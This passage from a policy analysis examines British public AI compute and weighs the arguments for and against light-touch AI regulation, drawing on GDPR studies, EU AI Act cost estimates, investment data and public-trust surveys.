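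Two planned public supercomputers would add little to the UK's AI energy demand, although their power use sounds alarming when compared with familiar buildings. The Edinburgh supercomputer will have 24 megawatts available, about 14 times the average consumption of the city's airport. DSIT asks hosts for 20 to 30 megawatts for the next AIRR machine in its *Expression of Interest* (2026). Together the two machines would need at most 54 megawatts, under 1% of the 6 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity that DSIT forecasts the UK will need by 2030.

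The electricity bill is a more serious concern. At full power, a 24-megawatt machine uses about 210 gigawatt-hours a year. If electricity cost 20p per kilowatt-hour, that would cost £42 million a year, or £210 million over five years. A government that buys the machine without securing money to run it could end up unable to afford to use it.

Critics can also object that public compute gives taxpayers' money to chip makers that hardly need it. Most purchases of AI hardware do, but the state gets a working computer in return, and its orders are too small to matter much to Nvidia. The plan to support new chip designers carries a different risk. If officials choose hardware mainly to help its manufacturer, scientists may get a machine that few of them can use well. Novel chips often need new software, and EPCC notes that researchers have spent much of the decade adapting their programs to GPUs.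 DSIT has limited the risk by including a core of established chips.

### Public compute and regulation

A government could try attaching conditions to the use of its computers as a substitute for regulation. AIRR already does this on a small scale, since reviewers assess whether a project is responsible and officials can take back computing time for national needs. But the conditions apply only to people who ask for the compute. The developers that cause most concern have far larger machines of their own, and even AIRR's biggest award provides only a fifth of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

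Public compute can support regulation, although the amount of computing is seldom the main obstacle. Suppose the FCA wanted to know whether an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters underrated loan applicants with foreign names. Its staff could write a million fictional applications, in pairs that differed only in the name. If each had 1,000 tokens and the model used two operations per parameter to read a token, the test would take:

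10^6 × 10^3 × 2 × (7 × 10^10) = 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about 100 GPU hours at 40% use, or 1% of a Gateway award. Even at a tenth of that efficiency, the FCA could run the test within the smallest allocation. For a closed model, it could pay for access like any other customer.

The regulator would still need staff who could design the test, data on how banks use the model, and legal authority to act on the result. The government has committed up to £2 billion to public compute, 200 times the £10 million it offered for these needs in 2024.

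Much of what AIRR does has little to do with regulation. Better cancer vaccines and earlier diagnosis of sick cows are reasons to fund research, and ministers should judge that spending against other ways to support science. National compute programmes are also a small part of British AI use. Salmon cites an estimate by the consultancy Technopolis that they meet about 15% of demand for advanced compute, but this seems too high. Technopolis puts total demand at 33 to 40 billion GPU hours a year, and 15% of that would be at least 5 billion, about a hundred times what Isambard-AI can supply. Technopolis acknowledges that its survey probably over-represented people who already use the national machines. Nearly all the AI that British regulators deal with will therefore run on computers that the government neither owns nor allocates.

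## The arguments for and against light-touch regulation

Supporters of light-touch regulation, meaning few binding duties and little prior approval, make five main claims: rules written early will be wrong, compliance costs fall hardest on small firms, investment moves to lenient countries, existing law already covers most harms, and large companies shape new rules to suit themselves. Some of these claims may hold for a start-up selling hiring software but not for a company training frontier models.

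In Britain, the case for light-touch regulation comes mainly from two reviews for the government. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the chief scientific adviser, led the *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (2023). Matt Clifford, one of Vallance's expert advisers, wrote the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). Clifford called the country's approach "a source of strength" compared with stricter places. But he also wrote that clear rules give businesses the confidence to invest, and he asked ministers to explain quickly how they would regulate frontier models.

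The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* reports that President Trump signed an order on "removing barriers" to American AI in his first week back in office. A few weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit that the EU was "late to the race" because of its digital rules. Those rules also have critics in Europe, including Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. His 2024 report on competitiveness counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks.

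### Rules written too early

Vallance reported that industry saw "a greater risk from regulating too early" than from regulating too late. He recommended flexible rules while a technology is new, experiments such as regulatory sandboxes as it grows, and international harmonisation once it is established.

The history of the EU AI Act supports the worry about timing. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose models, and legislators had to add one during negotiations after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They chose training compute as a measure of capability, but it became less reliable within months of the law's publication.

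But late rules can be wrong too. Facebook opened in 2004, and Parliament had nearly two decades of experience with social networks when it passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, yet the Act still left out many standalone chatbots. The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in 1980: a new technology is easy to control, but by the time people understand it, controlling it is hard. Waiting therefore has drawbacks as well as benefits, and a government should wait longer where it could still correct its mistake afterwards.

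Vallance's evidence on timing also came from companies that would have to obey the rules. They may have been right, but they had an interest in the answer. His review set no test for when it would stop being too early to regulate, so a government could use the argument indefinitely.

The review itself asked for new rules where their absence held companies back. British drone operators had to prove that they were safe but had no settled standard to meet. Switzerland used a ten-step method for assessing the risk of a flight, which let start-ups enter the market cheaply while meeting high safety standards. Vallance wanted Britain's aviation regulator to set an operating standard too. Frontier developers may face a similar choice between meeting a published test and negotiating with officials case by case, and the published test is not obviously more burdensome.

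### Compliance costs and small firms

Many compliance costs are fixed, so they weigh more heavily on smaller firms. A €50,000 legal review costs 5% of annual revenue for a firm that earns €1 million, but 0.005% for one that earns €1 billion. This claim is the most secure of the five, though the size of the burden is much less certain.

Estimates of the EU AI Act's cost depend on how many systems are high-risk. The study behind the Commission's cost figures estimated that a company with no quality management system would face extra costs of up to about 17% of its investment in a high-risk system. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, estimated a total cost of €31 billion over five years. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the Commission's study, objected that this total applied the 17% to all AI spending.

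The Commission had assumed that 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk. The lawyer Tom Whittaker, in *EU AI Act*, describes a survey of more than 100 AI start-ups and 15 venture capital firms that put the share at 33% or more. If high-risk systems cost as much to build as other systems, the average burden would be:

| Share of systems that are high-risk | Extra cost as a share of all AI spending |
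|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% |
| 15% | 2.6% |
| 33% | 5.6% |
| 100% | 17% |

The 33% figure is probably too high, because the start-ups were judging a draft of the law and legislators later added the exception for narrow or preparatory tasks. But a company whose only product is a high-risk system could still pay the full 17%, whatever the average.

#### The GDPR and apps

More detailed evidence on small firms comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on the Google Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but about 600,000 left in the quarter when the law took effect. The number of apps on offer fell by roughly a third between late 2017 and the end of 2018, and the rate of new app releases fell by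 47.2%.

The apps that left together held about 3.3% of the market, so their departure alone would have done consumers little harm. The apps that were never launched mattered more, because developers cannot easily predict which products will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall.

The research's main weakness is that it has no comparison group unaffected by the GDPR. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers left the store. In six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan, the figure ranged from 37.7% to 50%. Janßen and colleagues think the rates are similar because the GDPR affected developers everywhere, but some other worldwide change could produce the same pattern. Their best evidence against another cause is the timing of the exits and the kind of app that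 left. Among apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to a user's location or contacts, 29.7% left within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of the others.

They also estimated that the law would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about 32%. This figure comes from a model, and it falls to about 13% if apps are much closer substitutes than the researchers assumed. Neither figure includes the value of better privacy, which was the law's purpose. The share of new apps asking for at least one sensitive permission fell from about 50% to 44%, though part of that decline had begun earlier.

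The finding applies best to small companies that sell inexpensive AI products in regulated fields, such as a two-person firm with an app that marks exams. Some of them would probably leave the market rather than prepare a conformity assessment. The finding applies less well to AI as a whole, because the GDPR covers almost any app that handles personal data, while the AI Act's heavy duties apply only to listed uses. It barely applies to frontier developers, who will not abandon a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars because of legal costs.

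#### Thresholds

Legislators often exempt small firms from regulation, but this can discourage innovation among firms just below the size threshold. Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen (2023) studied this problem in France in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*. French firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. The share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below that size.

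A drop could have other causes, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at how firms responded when demand grew in their export markets. Firms usually innovated more, but those with just under 50 employees responded much less, apparently because growth would bring them under the rules. Using a model of the whole economy, they estimated that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits, reduce innovation by 5.7%, and lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

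The loss appeared only in patents for small improvements, and radical innovation did not fall. A firm that is going to cross the threshold anyway has a reason to attempt something large enough to justify the cost.

These were labour rules and the outcome was patents, so the 5.7% figure is little guide to the likely effect of an AI law. The more useful finding is that companies may limit their growth to stay below a regulatory threshold. California's heaviest duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue. If they cost a developer $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue at the threshold, and few companies would stop growing to avoid it. A compute threshold is easier to avoid, because a developer could end a training run at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold, and lose little capability. That would be a problem for safety as well as for innovation, since regulators would learn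 less about a model nearly as capable as those they supervise.

### Where investment goes

The GDPR also provides the best-known evidence that rules drive investment away. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture capital deals in the EU with deals elsewhere before and after the law took effect. INFORMS, the journal's publisher, summarizes the main results in *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). A follow-up paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), separated American investors from European ones.

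| EU deals, relative to deals in US ventures | Change in monthly number |
|---|---|
| All ventures | −26.1% |
| Ventures that rely more on data | About −31% |
| Ventures up to three years old | −30.3% |
| Deals led by US investors | −20.6% |
| Deals led by EU investors | −13.0%, not statistically significant |

The first three rows come from the earlier research and the last two from the follow-up, which used slightly different data. Both used a difference-in-differences design, which measures how much more the EU changed than the comparison group did and so removes trends that affected both.

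The design can overstate the loss if money moves from one group to the other. Suppose the EU and the US each have 100 deals a month, and investors move ten deals from the EU to the US. The EU now has 90 and the US 110, so the EU appears 18% worse off although it lost only 10% of its deals. Comparing the EU with the rest of the world gave similar results, so such shifts are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

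American investors also changed how they invested. The probability that a deal would combine EU and US investors rose by about 37%, mostly because Americans joined deals that Europeans led. A local partner can judge legal risk more easily, so this fits the idea that uncertainty about the law was part of the problem. Jia and colleagues point out that start-ups did not know which methods of compliance courts would accept, and that the large platforms many of them relied on announced their own plans only around the deadline. The negative effects were largest in the first six months, according to INFORMS. (Data Catalyst, a policy institute, supported two of the four economists behind the follow-up.)

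This evidence is fairly good for young firms whose products depend on data, including many AI start-ups. It does not show that companies can escape a law by moving. The AI Act applies to anyone who sells in the EU, so a hiring-software company that moves from Berlin to Boston must still comply if it keeps its German customers. Moving helps only if a company gives up its EU customers or if the rules apply to development itself, as a training licence would.

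For frontier developers, location depends heavily on electricity, chips, capital and skilled staff. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress update, credits five "AI Growth Zones" with £28.2 billion of investment. The zones offer easier planning and better access to power. The investment figure is the government's own, and some of the money might have come anyway, but it suggests that data centre builders value these advantages.

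#### Bradford's explanation of Europe's lag

The law professor Anu Bradford (2024) argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* that Europe has so few large technology companies because the EU has not reproduced basic features of the American system, not because its digital laws are strict. These features include deeper capital markets, a single large market, lenient bankruptcy laws, and openness to foreign talent.

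The timing supports her argument. Amazon, Google and Facebook were dominant long before the GDPR took effect in 2018. Europe had a data protection law from 1995, but it was weaker and lightly enforced.

Figures on venture capital also support her argument, and they come from the same economists who found harm from the GDPR. Over the past decade, annual venture investment averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States. Since 2013, the US has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion, compared with 11 in the EU. Even if the GDPR had cut EU investment by 26% throughout the decade, investment without it would have averaged about 0.27% of GDP, still well under half the American figure.

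Bradford's argument therefore convincingly explains the overall gap, but it does not refute the research on the GDPR, because a law can reduce investment by a quarter in a market that was already small for other reasons. Jia and colleagues note that Draghi blamed both Europe's weak venture capital and its regulatory burdens. The European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025) concentrates on venture capital and recommends a stronger capital base. If Bradford is right, a stronger capital base would do more for European AI than repealing the AI Act.

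### Research on AI rules themselves

Nobody can yet measure what it costs to comply with the AI Act's high-risk duties, because those duties do not apply until December 2027. Until then, researchers can study only how companies behave in anticipation of them.

One way to estimate how regulation affects innovation is to compare the number of new AI start-ups in Europe and America before and after the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. But ChatGPT appeared 19 months later and set off an investment boom centred on a few American companies, so Europe would probably have fallen behind in this comparison even without an AI law.

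Investment totals have a similar weakness, because one deal can make a country's policy look like a success or a failure. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that very large deals made up about 73% of the value of global AI investment. In one set of European figures, IT infrastructure took 65% of AI venture capital in 2025, but most of that came from a single combination of investor and country. Among the 27 EU members alone, infrastructure's share was 28%. The number of deals is therefore a better guide than their total value.

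Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a survey in which a third of European developers at small technology companies said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60% had made no such changes. The reasons for the changes mostly concerned data handling and safety checks, so some were probably due to the GDPR. Removing a feature is also a loss only if the feature was worth having, and the law is meant to remove some features, such as one that infers job applicants' ethnicity without telling them.

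The position paper *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) makes this point about innovation in general. It also notes that the AI Act includes relief for small firms. Each member state must provide a regulatory sandbox, and a company that follows the agreed plan in good faith cannot be fined under the Act for what it does there. This fairly corrects the idea that the Act only adds burdens, but it rests on the text of the law and does not show that start-ups find the sandboxes useful.

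### Existing law and cautious regulators

The claim that existing law already covers most harms is largely true for a bank that scores loans but mostly false for a frontier developer's internal tests. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that recruitment, policing and parts of government, which fall between those cases, had no regulator fully in charge. Even where the law covers a harm, it may not be enforced. Besides relying on existing law, Clifford asked ministers to fund regulators' AI skills and described some of the needs as urgent. In January 2026 the government listed a £3.6 million fund for those skills and an £8.9 million fund for regulators' innovation projects.

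Vallance argued that existing regulators are too cautious. Newspapers and MPs will blame a medicines regulator if it approves a diagnostic tool that injures ten people, but if it delays a tool that would have saved a hundred, those patients will never know that earlier approval could have saved them. Vallance found that the rewards for approving new products were unclear, and that regulators could reduce risk in ways that hold back innovation.

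Clifford proposed that every regulator report annually on how it had enabled AI-driven growth, with figures such as how long its licensing decisions take. If that failed, a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" could issue pilot licences that override sector rules. Ministers adopted the annual reports. Critics at Just Security, an American legal publication, objected that this ranks innovation above regulation.

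Both sides have a point. Delay harms people, and a regulator that never measures delay will tend to ignore it. But a regulator that has to publish its approval times and not the injuries it prevented will tend to neglect safety. Regulators could easily publish both, along with the number of products they approved and later had to withdraw.

### Large companies and the rules

Vance argued in his summit speech that when a large company requests safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Heavy rules can protect an established firm by keeping out rivals that cannot afford lawyers.

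Some evidence for this comes from the GDPR. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15% just after the law took effect, and that the market became about 17% more concentrated, with Google gaining share. By the end of the year, websites were using as many suppliers as before.

Some frontier developers have asked for rules. Anthropic supported California's SB 53 before it became law. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told US senators in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told them that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. A company's request for regulation is therefore weak evidence of what it will accept once a bill exists.

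A better test is who has to comply. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to large developers, so if anything they put Anthropic at a disadvantage compared with a start-up. Requiring a licence for every company that trains or adapts a model would favour large developers instead. Vance's suspicion that safety rules serve incumbents is therefore reasonable for that kind of licensing, but hard to defend for rules like SB 53's.

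Large companies also spend money to prevent rules. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates opposed to strict AI regulation. Industry influence on policy is a reason to make rules simple enough for outsiders to check, but is not by itself a reason to make them light or heavy.

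### Costs that fall on other people

The economic case for stricter rules is that a developer does not pay for all the harm it may cause. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing £10 billion of damage, and its developer could pay at most £1 billion before going bankrupt. A £30 million precaution that halved the chance would save society £50 million on average (0.5% of £10 billion) but the company only £5 million (0.5% of £1 billion), so a company that considered only its own costs would not pay for it.

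Supporters of light-touch regulation can answer that reputation, insurance and liability narrow this gap, and for ordinary harms they often do. A bank that wrongly rejects customers loses business and may have to pay compensation. The largest AI developers could also pay far more than £1 billion. The gap remains wide for a small company with few assets and a powerful open-weight model. It also remains wide for any company whose product could contribute to a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth, such as a pandemic, whose victims no developer could compensate.

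Clifford's proposed central body would widen the gap during its trials, because it would take on all liability for the products it licensed. Firms would be more willing to experiment, and taxpayers would carry the risk. That is defensible for a small, closely supervised trial of prescription software, but the state would need to limit the size of each trial.

Some harms are also impossible to reverse. Supporters of light-touch regulation say that a government can learn more by waiting before it acts, which is a good reason to delay a rule about customer service chatbots. The same argument favors acting early when the product is a downloadable model with dangerous abilities, because nobody can recall the copies. The EU took about eight months to postpone its high-risk rules, so even a large central law is easier to undo than such a release.

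In the Action Plan, Clifford made a similar argument about uncertainty but applied it to investment. He judged that the risks of underinvesting in AI were much greater than those of overinvesting, and called this an "asymmetric bet". The same reasoning supports early safety rules for frontier models. If AI progress slows, a duty to report incidents will have created some paperwork for a few large companies, but if progress continues quickly, governments without such a duty may learn about a serious failure too late.

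Under a voluntary system, developers also judge their own safety. Outsiders rarely see internal decisions, so the former employees who took their safety concerns to Byrne's committee are valuable witnesses, although people who resign over a disagreement are not typical of a company's staff. Independent checks directly address the problem of developers assessing themselves, and they can cost little compared with the product. If a model cost £500 million to train and an outside audit cost £5 million, the audit would add 1% to the training cost.

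### The cost of not knowing the rules

Too few rules can also hurt companies, because they cannot tell what is legal. Britain's light-touch approach has given AI developers neither permission to train on copyrighted work nor a clear prohibition. In March 2023 Vallance urged the government to settle how copyright applies to AI training, and said Britain had 12 to 24 months to become one of the best places to start an AI company. Clifford wrote in January 2025 that the uncertainty had "gone on too long". The AI minister was still describing the problem in the autumn of 2026.

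A recent thesis offers some evidence that a clear law can attract investment. Soares (2026) studied the EU's regulation of markets in crypto-assets, which set common rules for cryptocurrency companies, by comparing European start-ups with similar firms in California, Hong Kong and Singapore from 2021 to mid-2025. She estimated that the regulation raised the European firms' quarterly venture funding by 7% to 9%. Late-stage funding rose by 14% to 17%, but early-stage funding did not change significantly.

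This differs from the GDPR result, perhaps because the two laws did different things. Crypto companies had faced doubts about whether their business was lawful, and the regulation gave them a licence valid across the EU. The GDPR placed new duties on companies already operating legally. An AI law could resemble either. A statute that specified exactly what evidence hospitals need before they buy a diagnostic tool might increase sales, whereas one that required "sufficiently representative" data without setting a standard would mostly add legal work.

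The lack of a gain in early-stage funding is worrying because light-touch policy is supposed to help new companies. A licence may be most valuable to firms that are already large enough to obtain one.

The clarity of regulation is therefore separate from its strictness. Banks lack clarity both in Britain, where the rules are broad and flexible, and in the EU, where the law is detailed but its standards are mostly unfinished. A short list of firm requirements could cost a small company less than either approach.

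### Public trust and adoption

The last argument for stricter rules is that people will not use AI they distrust. Clifford accepted part of this argument and wrote that regulation and safety testing can support adoption.

Surveys consistently find that the public wants regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 3,500 UK residents for a March 2025 report. They found that 72% would feel more comfortable with AI if laws and regulations governed it, up from 62% in their survey two years earlier. They also found that 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm, a power that no British authority has over frontier models as such.

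Questions like these do not mention any drawback, so people have little reason to say no. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to choose, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development, and 9% preferred faster development. This is stronger evidence of what voters want, although few people can estimate what they would lose from slower development.

The link from rules to trust, and from trust to use, is much less certain. In 2025 the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 70% thought AI needed regulation, and 46% were willing to trust AI. Trust was higher in emerging economies (57%) than in advanced ones (39%), although advanced economies usually have stronger regulators. Income, age and experience with technology also differ between the two groups, so this does not show that regulation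 reduces trust, but it does make it hard to argue that regulation is the main source of trust.

People also use products they say they distrust, as the history of social media shows. The argument is more convincing where someone has to choose AI on another person's behalf. A hospital manager buying a diagnostic tool, or a head teacher buying a tutoring program, will have to defend the decision if it goes wrong, and can cite an independent approval. A frontier developer gains less from approval in its everyday sales, but it has more to lose from a competitor's accident. After a serious accident, customers might avoid every company's models, including those of a developer that had taken every precaution.
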